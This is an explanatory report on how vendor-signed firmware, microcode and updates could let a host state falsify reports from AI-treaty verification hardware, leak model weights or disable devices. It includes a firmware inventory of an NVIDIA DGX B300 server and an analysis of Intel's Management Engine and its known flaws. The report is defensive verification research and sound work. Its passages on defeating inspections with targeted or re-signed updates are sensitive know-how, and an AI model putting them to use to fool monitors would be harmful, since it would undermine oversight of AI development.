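# Vendor-controlled firmware, microcode and updates as a backdoor risk in hardware that verifies AI treaties

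## How signed firmware can change a device after it has been inspected

States that agree to limit how they train or deploy advanced AI will want to check that their rivals comply, and they may use hardware for part of that checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features inside AI chips that could log what the chips do, and separate devices that could tap the traffic between chips or measure their power use. The verifier is the state or body that checks compliance, and the host is the state or company whose AI hardware is inspected. In both designs, the verifier relies on reports from a component that a third party, the vendor, designed.

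The vendor matters because of firmware, the software that is stored in or loaded into a hardware component and controls how it works. Firmware sits in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vendors have good reason to make it replaceable. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) treats fixing security holes as the basic purpose of an update mechanism, and adds that the same mechanism can change settings and add functions. A device can therefore pass an inspection and behave differently after an update.

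Suppose two rival states have capped the size of AI training runs, and a monitoring device in a data centre in one of them, the host state, counts the computation each run uses. On Monday inspectors from both states examine the device, inside and out, and agree that it counts correctly. On Tuesday the vendor, a company in the host state, signs new firmware, and the device installs it without anyone opening the case. On Wednesday the host trains a model well over the cap, but the device reports a run well under it.

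### What happens when a chip starts

When a chip powers on, it first runs its boot ROM, code that the factory fixes permanently in the chip and that no update can change. Nothing runs earlier that could check this code, so it usually serves as the device's root of trust, the part that every other security check assumes works correctly.

A server's main processor also needs microcode as soon as it starts. This low-level code inside the processor defines how some of its instructions work, and the vendor can patch it. According to *Microcode updates*, documentation from the open-source firmware project coreboot, a processor core comes out of reset running microcode from an internal ROM, and this microcode often contains bugs. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* describes how the processor finds a patch in the main board's flash memory and loads it before the first instruction of the BIOS, the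 firmware that starts the rest of the machine. The operating system can load a newer patch later, even in the middle of a workload. A reset generally clears the patch, so the machine has to load it again at every start.

The check on firmware depends on two pieces of cryptography. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short string. Changing one bit of the file changes the string unpredictably, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same one. A digital signature uses a pair of keys: the vendor guards the secret one, the signing key, and the device carries the matching public key. If F is the firmware and H the hash function, the vendor computes

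s = Sign(signing key, H(F))

and ships s along with F. The device hashes the file it has received and accepts it only if

Verify(public key, H(F), s) = true.

In secure boot, each stage of start-up applies this test to the next and runs it only if the signature is valid. On iPhones and iPads, for example, the boot ROM holds Apple's public key and checks the bootloader, which then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system (Apple, *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*). Many devices also have anti-rollback, a mechanism (often a one-way counter in fuses) that stops them from accepting older firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes it as comparing the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory.

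All of this happens locally. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), which covers the version of secure boot used on ordinary PCs and servers, says that secure boot has essentially no way to prove its state to an outsider. Measurement and attestation fill that gap. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code a device has loaded. In an example from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, code in ROM measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. An attestation is a signed report of such measurements to an outside party, which compares them with its reference values, the measurements it expects. The reliability of the comparison depends on who supplied the reference values and on whether the measuring code reports accurately.

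### What a valid signature proves

Neither formula refers to what F does. In *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) write that a code signature guarantees that nobody has modified the code since it was signed and that a particular party had control of it at that time. They add that the signer may take further steps to confirm that the code is trustworthy. Those steps are optional and happen on the signer's premises, and the device cannot tell whether anyone took them.

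Signature checks are good enough for most customers. A bank that buys servers trusts the vendor, and the checks keep everyone else's code out. The verifier in the example is worried about the vendor itself. Baker and colleagues observe that hardware security researchers often assume an untrusted manufacturer, and that an untrusted designer poses further problems. For example, the designer could "abuse their usual authority to sign firmware updates". The device's signature check on Tuesday correctly passed because the vendor had approved the code.

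### Monday's checks on Wednesday

What survives of the inspection depends on whether an update can reach the thing the inspectors looked at.

| What the inspectors did on Monday | Where it stands on Wednesday |
|---|---|
| Took a random sample of the chips apart, layer by layer, and compared the circuits with the design | Holds. Firmware does not move transistors |
| Read the boot ROM and the public key inside it | Holds, and explains why the device accepted Tuesday's firmware |
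| Sealed the case and recorded its location and cabling | Holds while the seals are intact. The update broke none of them |
| Confirmed that secure boot was on | Probably holds, but it guarantees only that the vendor approved the code |
| Reviewed the firmware's source code | Still true of Monday's firmware, which the device no longer runs |
| Compared the firmware's measurement with a reference value | Lapsed. Only a fresh measurement could describe Wednesday's code |
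| Ran a training job of known size and checked the count | Lapsed |

A signed firmware update leaves the expensive checks of the device's physical hardware valid but invalidates the earlier checks on whether it counts correctly.

Keys are not always stored in ROM. On the PCs and servers that NSA discusses, the lists of trusted and forbidden code are kept in storage that anyone with the right higher-level key can rewrite, so an inspector's reading of those lists can also go out of date. A microcode reading is valid only until the next reset or patch.

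Anti-rollback gives the verifier very little protection because it only blocks older versions of the firmware. If the vendor signs a newer version after an inspection, the device will accept it, and the version counter may then stop the inspectors from restoring the version they reviewed. The vendor can sign the reviewed code again under a higher version number and return the device to something close to its original state before the next visit. An occasional check would miss this swap, so for on-chip verification, Baker and colleagues ask for evidence that the right firmware is continuously present.

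### Where bad firmware comes from

In the example, the vendor deliberately signed malicious code, either willingly or under orders from its government. The device behaves the same way in both cases. Malicious code may also be signed without the knowledge of the vendor's management. Cooper and colleagues list the signing of unauthorised code among the threats to any signing system.

Malicious firmware can carry a valid signature even when the vendor is innocent. Someone who steals the signing key can sign any firmware, and *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the security modules in cars, warns that a compromise at this level can spread malicious but validly signed firmware on a large scale. Carelessness can have a similar effect. According to NSA, companies in the PKFail incident shipped computers with test certificates still installed. Some test keys had already become public, so attackers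 could get past secure boot on such machines.

An attacker who breaks the mathematics behind a signature scheme can forge signatures without stealing the signing key. That possibility became less remote in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm and said that NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the findings affect any firmware signatures. If they do, a chip whose boot ROM can check only a broken signature scheme will keep accepting forged firmware for as long as it is in service, and either state, or a third one, could supply that firmware.

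Accidental bugs are another risk. NSA describes a flaw in a Windows bootloader that let attackers switch off secure boot's enforcement partway through start-up, while the machine still indicated that secure boot was active and enforcing. The BlackLotus malware exploited this flaw. Blocking the flawed bootloaders was difficult because the list of hashes to forbid was too long to fit in many machines' memory. Such flaws are common even in components built for security. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for root of trust and confidential computing (which protects data while a processor is working on it).

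These risks need different remedies. Securing the signing key more carefully doesn't stop a vendor from deliberately misusing it, and bugs can occur no matter who holds the key. It may be hard to tell afterwards whether a weakness was deliberate, because a vendor that planted one would have good reason to make it look like an ordinary mistake. The verifier would then have to decide whether to accuse a rival state based on what looks like a programming error.

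### What bad firmware can do

According to *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft (Regenscheid, 2017), an attacker could use a computer's firmware to alter low-level services, extract data, or make the machine inoperable, perhaps permanently. In treaty verification hardware, these attacks could produce false reports, leak secrets, or shut the device down. Which of these a state should fear most depends on which side the vendor supports.

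A signed firmware update installed after an inspection can make the device send false reports. A vendor on the host's side could use them to hide a violation, while a vendor loyal to the verifier could make a compliant host appear to be in violation.

Leaks mainly threaten the host. A device close enough to the AI chips to monitor what they compute may also have access to model weights, training data and code, and new firmware could send these out hidden in its ordinary reports. The device's private key must also stay secret. Petrie and Aarne want confidential storage in such devices partly because someone with a stolen key could falsify the device's claims.

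Shutdown is also mainly the host's concern. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI chips should need periodic authorisation from the company that provides the computing power, which would make smuggled chips less useful over time. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might add a similar requirement to existing chips, with the manufacturer or a regulator giving the permission. If a host depended on a foreign vendor's permission, the vendor could withhold it during a dispute and the host could lose the use of its data centres. So a vendor that the verifier is comfortable with may be unacceptable to the host.

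### Why the silicon can be perfect

A vendor can change a device after inspection by signing a firmware update, without hiding extra circuitry in the chip at the factory. Even if inspectors scanned every layer of every chip, they would find nothing wrong, because the working signature checker and the vendor's public key that allow the change are part of the approved design.

Many treaty proposals rely on being able to change devices through firmware updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an update could restrict chips to approved functions, for example by blocking training across more than 16 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training). If an update can impose such a limit, a later one could lift it, either for everyone or only for one favoured customer.

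Refusing all updates would leave a device's bugs unfixed and could stop it from working properly. Intel regards a processor without the correct microcode patch as operating out of specification, and coreboot describes newer machines as nearly impossible to start without one. The alternative is to share control over updates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices that accept an update only with the signatures of designated approvers, who could come from both sides of a treaty.

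Anyone assessing a component for treaty verification therefore has to establish who can change it, when, and whether anyone would notice. The monitoring device can be changed at any time between inspections by the vendor, or by anyone who steals or forges the vendor's signature, provided they can get the file onto the device. The device's own reports will not reveal the change, and examining other devices of the same model may not reveal it either. The vendor could send a targeted update, which is validly signed but delivered to, or active on, only selected devices, while every other customer receives clean code.

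These questions apply to every microcontroller in a server that has programmable firmware. According to Regenscheid's draft, a single system contains tens or even hundreds of them, depending on the machine. On many servers they include a management engine, a separate processor built into the chipset or CPU that runs vendor-signed code outside the operating system's control. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's board that lets operators control the machine remotely even when it is off.

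## Listing every part of an AI server that a vendor can update

A verifier cannot judge an update channel it does not know about, so the work starts with an inventory. NVIDIA, the US company that designs most of the world's AI chips, publishes enough about one current server, the DGX B300, to attempt an inventory from public documents. NVIDIA lists the server's main parts as eight B300 GPUs, two Intel Xeon processors, two NVSwitch chips that carry data between the GPUs, eight ConnectX-8 network cards, ten drives and up to twelve power supplies. The server also has two BlueField-3 data processing units, which are network cards with their own processor and operating system.

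NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* has a 21-line table of components and their firmware versions. NVIDIA's update tool produces a second list by querying the server itself, and the sample output in *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* has 70 entries. Most of the extra entries are repeats, because the tool lists every GPU, network card and power supply separately. The tool also shows some parts that are missing from the release table, but it omits the drives, the on-board Intel network port and the TPM (a chip that stores start-up measurements and signs reports of them). Neither list includes CPU microcode.

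The table below merges the two lists and adds what they leave out. NVIDIA names the makers of most parts but not who holds the signing keys, so the signer column gives the most likely holder. The last column is an inference from each part's position in the server.

| Component | Likely signer | Country | How updates arrive | Survives a restart? | Own network access? | What it could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
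| System firmware (UEFI) | NVIDIA | US | Through the BMC or the operating system | Yes | At start-up, through the network cards | Measurements of the bootloader and operating system |
| CPU microcode | Intel | US | Inside the system firmware, or from the operating system | No, it reloads at each start | No | Any hash or count that the CPU computes |
| Management engine or CPU security processor | Intel | US | Probably inside the system firmware; by microcode in one known case | Depends on the part | Unclear | Start-up checks and platform status |
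| External roots of trust | NVIDIA | US | Through the BMC or the operating system | Yes | No | Measurements of the BMC, UEFI and NVSwitches |
| TPM | Not named | Unknown | In a package of its own | Yes | No | The signed record of start-up |
| BlueField-3 units | NVIDIA | US | Through a BMC or the operating system | Yes | Yes | Records of storage and management traffic |
| ConnectX-8 cards | NVIDIA | US | In the GPU tray package | Yes | Yes | Volume of traffic between servers |
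| On-board network port | Intel | US | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Records of management traffic |
| BMCs (server and GPU tray) | NVIDIA | US | Over the management network or from the operating system | Yes | Yes, a dedicated port on the server's BMC | Version lists, power readings, event logs |
| GPUs | NVIDIA | US | In the GPU tray package and in the driver | Only the first of these | No | The GPU's own measurements and activity counts |
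| NVSwitches | NVIDIA | US | In the GPU tray package | Yes | No | Volume of traffic between GPUs |
| PCIe switches, which link the CPUs to other cards | Broadcom | US | Through the BMC | Yes | No | Data on its way to or from a card |
| Drives | Micron; SK hynix | US; South Korea | Probably with the maker's own tool | Yes | No | Stored logs and files |
| Programmable logic chips (CPLDs, FPGA) | NVIDIA | US | Through the BMC | Yes | No | Whether a reset or power cut took place |
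| Power supplies | Delta or LiteON | Taiwan | Through the BMC | Yes | No | Power readings |

Most new firmware takes effect only after some kind of restart. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, the BMC needs only its own reset, while the UEFI, the PCIe switches and the GPU tray need the whole server to power off and on again. For the external roots of trust and the CPLDs, someone has to cut mains power to every power supply. A verifier could detect that cut, but would need its own meter on the supply cable, because the server's power readings pass through firmware in the power supplies and the BMC.

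Two servers of the same model can also run different firmware, so an inventory of one does not cover the other. NVIDIA's *Updating Firmware for Individual Motherboard Tray Components* explains how an operator can update a single part, down to one power supply out of twelve. The *DGX B300 User Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) explains that the server installs only newer versions by default, but an administrator can override this with one setting, so the default is no substitute for anti-rollback fuses.

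### Counting the signing authorities

A signing authority here is an organisation whose signature is enough to get new code into at least one part. A single DGX B300 has at least seven: NVIDIA, Intel, Broadcom, Micron, SK hynix, the maker of the power supplies and the unnamed maker of the TPM. The latest release table lists Delta power supplies, but NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* also lists a LiteON model, so a data centre with both kinds would have eight.

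The server probably also trusts code signed by Microsoft. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025), from the firmware security company Binarly, describes a program that could bypass secure boot on almost any machine because it was signed with a Microsoft certificate that nearly all machines trust. The boot menu in NVIDIA's user guide starts the operating system through a "shim", a small bootloader that Linux distributors usually ask Microsoft to sign. An inspector can check whether the server trusts Microsoft by reading its list of trusted keys.

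The count assumes that every part checks signatures. Broadcom advertises PCIe switches that run only authenticated firmware, and NVIDIA's user guide describes a "Secure Flash" feature that keeps unsigned images off the server. It is unclear from these descriptions whether each drive and power supply checks its own firmware or relies on the BMC to do so. If a part doesn't check signatures itself, anyone who controls the BMC can replace its firmware without the maker's key.

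NVIDIA probably also controls the signatures for 15 of the 21 lines in its release table, including all the external roots of trust. Of the seven signing authorities, four are American, one is Taiwanese, one is South Korean, and one has an unknown maker. If these servers were in a Chinese data centre, American inspectors would have little reason to fear that a vendor was helping the host to cheat, though China might well fear leaks or a remote shutdown. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have to worry about false reports from almost every line of the table.

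### Which entries to investigate first

No inspectorate can investigate all fifteen rows at once, so the table lists them in order of priority. It ranks parts first by whether they measure code in other parts, then by whether they can read or write main memory, and then by whether they can reach a network. Each later criterion only breaks ties left by the earlier ones.

Parts that measure other parts come first because bad firmware in them can make every other row look clean. According to NVIDIA's attestation document for one of its switch trays, each external root of trust measures itself and one part it protects, such as the BMC or the UEFI. The DGX B300 tool shows seven of these roots. If the one protecting the BMC reports a false hash, even a flawless review of the BMC's source code doesn't help, because the BMC could be running different code. The UEFI belongs in this group because it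 measures the bootloader, and microcode belongs because it can redefine the instructions the CPU uses to compute hashes. Both also have full access to memory, so they rank above the roots of trust and the TPM.

These parts change as often as any others. The release after NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* updated the TPM and five of the six entries listed for the GPU tray, including the tray's roots of trust.

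Memory access comes second because it lets a part alter a program after someone has measured it, or copy model weights without accessing any file. On an AI server, GPU memory should count as main memory. The eight GPUs have 2.3 terabytes of memory, slightly more than the 2 terabytes of ordinary memory the server ships with, and they usually hold the model. The NVSwitches therefore rank above the power supplies. A GPU or network card that measures only its own firmware stays in this second group, because a false measurement from it would hide only changes to that firmware.

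A network connection lets a part leak data or receive instructions, but a part that can neither measure code nor read memory has little to leak. On this server, network access therefore matters only for ranking parts that are otherwise tied.

The BMC is the hardest part to classify. It collects measurements from the roots of trust and delivers most of the other parts' updates. If the roots sign their reports, bad BMC firmware could withhold a report but not change it. It is unclear from NVIDIA's guides whether the BMC can reach main memory. Where access is uncertain, it should be assumed until someone shows otherwise, so the BMC belongs in the second group.

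### How inventories go wrong

Some processors are missing from every list that the server's maker publishes. In August 2025, Intel (2025) disclosed a flaw in an "out of band management service module" inside some Xeon 6 processors, the family that the DGX B300 uses, and issued microcode to fix it. The module is on neither of NVIDIA's lists. A security advisory pointed to this hidden processor, so an inspector should search the advisories for every chip on the board.

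A single line can also cover several programs. NVIDIA's release table gives one version number for the ConnectX-8, but NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has separate hashes for the card's network firmware and for something called "PSC" firmware. The BlueField-3 line covers even more, because the card takes its own Ubuntu image as well as network firmware, as NVIDIA's *Deploying BlueField Software Using BFB from BMC* describes. NVIDIA (2026) also documents separate updates for the card's own BMC and for a chip called the CEC. The update tool shows twelve entries marked "SMA" that have no line in the release table. One can find such cases by comparing the list of updates with the list of measurements and looking for entries that appear in only one.

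Drivers can carry firmware too. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the GPU's driver loads some of the GPU's firmware from files in the operating system. The GPU signs measurements of that firmware, but NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver that loaded it. An ordinary software update can therefore change what a GPU runs while its listed firmware version stays the same. Two signs that a driver loads firmware are firmware files in the operating system's folders and GPU measurements that change after a driver update.

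Some components also load firmware for others, so a part's version can change without anyone choosing to update it. To update anything on the GPU tray through the BMC's interface, an operator sends the whole package to a single target, and the tray distributes it. On NVIDIA's switch tray, the BMC package always includes an image for the FPGA. Inspecting a package may not reveal what it contains, because NVIDIA encrypts its firmware images, with a different key for each class of firmware.

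Licensed code is harder to spot, because the final signature doesn't show where the code came from. The sample inventory in NVIDIA's user guide has a data field named "Ami", which suggests that the BMC runs code from AMI, a US company that licenses firmware to many server makers. If NVIDIA signs the finished image, AMI would not count as another signing authority, but its engineers could still put code into the image. Intel similarly contributes to the UEFI. Even the open-source alternative from coreboot needs binary files from Intel to start this generation of Xeon.

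Companies that share code sometimes share keys. Matrosov and Pagani trace a 2022 leak of firmware that combined work by Intel, the firmware company Insyde and Lenovo. The leak included private keys, some of which matched devices from Supermicro, which had no visible part in that project. The usual clues to such sharing are other companies' names in data fields, certificates and copyright notices. Licensed circuit designs leave fewer traces, and Flashbots' *ZTEE* points out that chip designers often have no legal right to publish the parts they license, such as memory controllers.

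Some lists are wrong or out of date. NVIDIA's user guide includes updates for "retimers", chips that clean up signals on the motherboard, but the B300's release tables contain none. The mention may be left over from the previous model, whose component list in NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.6* includes retimers from Astera Labs. The B300 tool also shows two cards whose label suggests the older ConnectX-7, although their version numbers follow the BlueField-3 pattern. The hardware list gives the speed of the B300's on-board network port as 10 gigabits per second, but the release table labels the port "Intel NIC 1G".

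Even a correct firmware inventory can list different parts at different times. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article explains that the GPU board in one of its servers disappears from the inventory whenever the server is off. Inspectors should therefore read the inventory with the server on and with it off, and compare both readings with the chips they can see on the boards. They should also keep their own copy of every firmware and driver package, because vendors can replace or withdraw them, as Cisco warns buyers of its GPU server.

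Public documents leave more uncertainty about the management engine than about any other row. NVIDIA's update guide mentions a PCH, the separate chipset in which Intel has traditionally placed its management engine. But according to the encyclopedia article *Granite Rapids*, this generation of Xeon can start without a PCH. Neither of NVIDIA's lists has an entry for management engine firmware, which could mean that the server has none or that the code arrives unlisted inside the UEFI image. An inspector would have to look for the chipset on the motherboard and, if it is absent, ask Intel and NVIDIA what runs in its place.

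## Judging the risk from Intel's Management Engine

Since 2008, almost every Intel chipset has contained a second, much smaller computer that starts before the main processor and runs only code that Intel has signed. Intel originally called it the Management Engine and now calls it the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME). Critics have accused Intel of building a backdoor, Intel has denied it, and researchers have spent years reverse-engineering the firmware. Most of the argument is about whether Intel could spy on the machine's owner. A treaty verifier also has to worry that Intel could help the owner cheat, because the owner is the host.

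### What the engine can reach

*Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security Technical White Paper* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022) describes the versions of the engine that Intel made for its Comet Lake, Tiger Lake and Alder Lake PC chips. The engine has a 32-bit processor based on Intel's 486 design, at most about 1.9 megabytes of its own memory, a boot ROM and cryptographic hardware. Its operating system derives from Minix, a small system originally written for teaching. The engine can use the computer's wired and wireless network connections, and it keeps running while the computer is off, as long as the board has power.

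Intel and its critics describe the engine's access to main memory differently. Gehler and colleagues write that it can reach a "limited number of interfaces" and that it reserves a small region of main memory for its own encrypted data. Outside researchers generally say that it can read nearly everything, and some evidence supports them, at least on old hardware. Around 2009, researchers ran their own code in the engine of Intel's Q35 chipset, and another researcher later built a keystroke logger that ran there. Intel added protections to the next chipset, but an assessor should still assume full access, because the engine's hardware can reach main memory and Intel's own firmware enforces some of the limits on that access.

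At start-up, before the main processor leaves reset, the engine also loads a patch into the chip's power controller, and the machine cannot start without that patch. The engine checks the firmware of several other blocks and holds the settings for Boot Guard, Intel's check on the first BIOS code. It can also act as a TPM. These functions put it in the top group of the inventory, among the parts that measure or check other parts' code.

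Intel keeps the engine's signing keys in a secured facility and changes them with each major generation. Computer makers distribute the updates, and a program in the operating system normally installs them. So the engine accepts new code only if Intel has signed it, but Intel needs someone else to install that code. In the treaty example, the host would do so willingly.

On recent PCs, the verifier can use the TPM to detect changes to the engine's firmware. The engine's boot ROM records a hash of the first piece of updatable firmware before running it, and later code can add to this record but cannot erase it. The BIOS then copies the result into the TPM. If new Intel-signed engine firmware were installed after an inspection, the next accurate TPM report should show a different hash. The hash would not reveal what the new code does, and the check does not work if the BIOS copies the wrong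 value.

### The engine and its remote-control product

Active Management Technology (AMT) is a product that runs on the engine, and people often confuse the two. AMT lets a company's IT staff use the network to see a PC's screen, restart the PC or start it from another disk, even when its operating system has crashed. Intel sells it for business PCs, and the owner can leave it switched off, but the engine still runs.

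The two also give an intruder different powers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, pointed out in 2017 that someone who breaks into AMT cannot read the computer's memory directly and has to work through the screen and keyboard or start a different operating system. Someone who runs code inside the engine can read the memory directly.

The distinction matters for AI servers because Gehler and colleagues state that servers do not support AMT. A server's BMC does that job instead. The security developer Matthew Garrett, posting as mjg59 (2017) in a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, explained that Xeon servers run a different set of engine firmware, called SPS, with much the same functions. A flaw in AMT is therefore little evidence that an AI server is vulnerable, but a flaw in the engine's core may well affect it.

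### What the accusations and the denial prove

Critics base their case mainly on what the engine can do. According to TechRepublic's *Is the Intel Management Engine a backdoor*, the security researcher Damien Zammit claimed in 2016 that it could read all of memory without the main processor detecting it and send network traffic past the operating system's firewall. Hackaday's *Neutralizing Intel's Management Engine* (2016) called it the "single most dangerous piece of computer hardware ever created". CNN (2024) reported that a Chinese industry group has since made accusations against Intel's chips.

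EFF made a narrower case in May 2017, objecting that Intel kept the engine's code secret and that owners could neither audit nor remove it. It asked Intel to document the engine's modules, let customers audit them and provide a supported way to switch the engine off. If that was impossible, EFF wanted a minimal version of the firmware that outsiders could check.

Intel's best-known answer came from Steve Grobman, one of its chief technology officers. TechRepublic quotes him as writing that "Intel does not put back doors in its products" and that the products do not give Intel access "without the explicit permission of the end user". Intel's general counsel, Steven Rodgers, has made a similar statement. Grobman also defended the engine's functions, saying that it helps companies manage their computers and that updating it lets Intel fix security holes after sale. Gehler and colleagues add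 that Intel has paid for external audits and independent code reviews.

It helps to ask how much each piece of evidence should change an assessor's mind. If B is the hypothesis that Intel deliberately built a backdoor and E is a piece of evidence, then

P(B | E) / P(not B | E) = [P(E | B) / P(E | not B)] × [P(B) / P(not B)].

Evidence changes the odds of a backdoor only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Closed, signed firmware hardly changes them, because vendors routinely ship it for ordinary commercial reasons. Intel's denial hardly changes them either, because the company would deny the accusation whether or not it was true.

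Stronger evidence would be an Intel-signed image with a hidden function, or unexplained differences between the firmware on one customer's machines and everyone else's. EFF and Zammit produced neither. This counts only slightly in Intel's favour, since a targeted update might be installed on a handful of machines that no researcher has examined.

The critics were right about the capability but overstated the secrecy. Hackaday complained in 2016 that outsiders could not look at the code. A year later the Moscow-based security company Positive Technologies worked out how Intel had compressed the firmware and published a tool for unpacking it, as the company explains in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*. Experts from a rival state can therefore study the engine without Intel's source code, though the work is slow and they would have to repeat at least some of it after every update.

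Grobman's wording also leaves a gap that matters more for treaties than for ordinary customers. The "end user" of a server in a monitored data centre is the host, so Intel could supply firmware that helps the host cheat without breaking this part of the promise, as long as the host agreed to install it. The verifier needs protection against Intel and the host acting together, which Intel was never asked to promise.

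### What researchers and attackers have done

The table lists the main public findings. The codes are catalogue numbers that an inspector can use to look up the affected models.

| Finding | Date | Chips affected | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could skip AMT's password check (CVE-2017-5689) | May 2017 | Business PCs with AMT, 2008 to 2017 | For remote attacks, AMT switched on and set up |
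| The PLATINUM group moved stolen documents over an AMT channel | June 2017 | PCs with AMT | The channel switched on; it is off by default |
| Outsiders could run their own code in the engine (INTEL-SA-00086) | November 2017 | PCs, tablets and servers, from Skylake (2015) to Coffee Lake (2017) | AMT not needed |
| Flaw in the engine's boot stage (CVE-2019-0090) | May 2019; wider alarm in March 2020 | Most chips before Ice Lake | A difficult, unreliable attack |
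| Researchers extracted the engine's root keys (partly through CVE-2021-0146) | Flaw in 2021; keys in 2024 or later | Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake Atom chips | Control of the machine |

The AMT flaw caused the most alarm but is the least relevant here. Hackaday's *Is Intel's Management Engine Broken* (2017) noted that AMT was present on only a small percentage of systems with Intel chipsets. PLATINUM is the only case in the table in which a known group used the technology in real attacks. The group did not need a backdoor from Intel, because it used a legitimate remote-management function to send documents out by a route that the operating system's firewall does not cover. A host could do the same with any management channel that inspectors overlook.

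The November 2017 findings are much more serious for servers. Positive Technologies had found a way to run unauthorised code in the engine, and Intel confirmed flaws in the firmware for PCs, tablets and servers. Owners had to wait for their computer's maker to release a fix. Even after the fix, someone who could write to the engine's part of the flash memory could reinstall the old version and use the flaw again. Intel introduced anti-rollback fuses in version 12, the engine's next generation, but the computer maker has to enable them.

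Nobody can patch the boot-stage flaw, because it is in the boot ROM. Intel's updates make the attack harder, but removing the flaw requires new chips. De Maesschalck (2020), in *Unfixable security flaw found in Intel CPU CSME*, reported that the flaw affected every Intel chip then on sale except the 10th-generation Ice Lake parts. Intel had issued a bulletin the year before, and its *CVE-2019-0090 Whitepaper* (2020) set out the technical details, which Intel seldom does for a flaw.

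Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key for Intel Security* shows that such flaws can expose a chip's secret keys. Each chip holds secret root keys in its fuses, encrypted with a key shared by all chips of the same generation. The researchers used the boot-stage flaw to read the boot ROM of one chip generation, but found the flaw too unstable for extracting keys. They used a second flaw to obtain the encrypted root keys on two generations of Atom chips. They then recovered the shared key for both generations and published it.

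An ordinary user might lose encrypted files this way. The engine also derives its attestation keys from these root keys, so anyone who has the root keys could build a fake device that answers as if it were the real chip, and a verifier might not be able to tell the two apart. The host owns the machines, can work on them in private and has a motive to try this. These Atom chips are out of production, but Positive Technologies notes that many embedded systems still use them, so one could easily end up inside a cheap monitoring device.

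Intel disputes how serious such extractions are. Responding to a researcher's claim in August 2024, Intel (2024) said that the extracted key was still encrypted and that breaking the encryption would expose only the one system under attack. This is somewhat reassuring where the encryption holds, but on the two Atom generations it no longer protects the engine's keys. Intel also told computer makers to finish locking their machines before shipping and to turn on anti-rollback, which suggests that some had not.

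Positive Technologies uses the word "backdoor" for one component, a debugging module that Intel's boot ROM will run if it finds a signed copy in flash memory. Gehler and colleagues mention the module openly. According to Positive Technologies, the boot ROM hides the root keys from all normal firmware but leaves them accessible while this module runs. Intel does not include the module in the firmware it ships, and Positive Technologies has never seen a copy, so it infers what the module can do from the boot ROM's behaviour. If it is right, Intel's signature could let someone copy a machine's identity, in addition to changing the engine's code. The module has an obvious use in diagnosing faulty chips, so it is poor evidence of bad intent, but it gives a verifier that distrusts Intel good reason not to rely on the engine's keys.

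The same researchers call the engine's security design highly reliable and blame the failure on mistakes in implementing it. Their judgement is worth taking seriously because they have done more than almost anyone to break the engine's security. Their explanation also fits the pattern in the table, which looks like ordinary engineering error, although a deliberate flaw could look the same.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 adds little about the engine itself. Intel disclosed a flaw in a Xeon 6 management module in August 2025, but it is unclear how that module relates to the CSME.

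### The setting made for the US government

In August 2017, Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting labelled "High Assurance Platform", the name of a security programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). When the researchers switched it on, the engine stopped responding to the operating system. Intel told them it had added the setting at the request of equipment manufacturers, who had a customer evaluating the NSA programme. Intel also said it had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it.

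The setting leaves part of the engine running. The boot ROM, the first loader, the kernel, a system library and the module that starts the hardware still run, and they set up the clocks, Boot Guard and the main processor. The engine then waits for a restart or shutdown without launching its main programs, such as those for remote management. The researchers found no code that would let the engine leave this state by itself, and were fairly sure that none existed.

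The setting protects against flaws only in the programs it keeps from starting. The November 2017 flaws were in code that still ran, so the setting did not protect against them. Pearson (2017), a free-firmware developer writing on coreboot's mailing list, objected to calling the engine "disabled" because the remaining parts were still open to attack.

The free tool me_cleaner deletes most of the engine's firmware. Its developers call the engine "an irremovable environment with an obscure signed proprietary firmware", according to The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017). The tool could shrink older versions of the firmware to 90 kilobytes, but version 11 needs at least 650. Deleting too much can stop the machine from starting, or make it shut down after about 30 minutes. Later versions of me_cleaner can also use the government setting. Purism and System76 have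 sold laptops with the engine limited in this way, and Dell has offered a similar option to military and government buyers.

Critics cite the setting as proof that the US government does not trust the engine. In a message that Shuster (2017) quoted on the same mailing list, Pearson wrote that the NSA "basically admits that the ME can't be trusted". As Intel explains it, the setting sounds like a routine request from a demanding customer, and Positive Technologies also thought that government agencies would typically want to reduce the risk of leaks. Both readings fit the facts, because an agency would want such a setting for its own machines whether it knew of a backdoor or merely expected bugs in a large body of privileged code. By the test above, the setting should barely change the odds of a deliberate backdoor.

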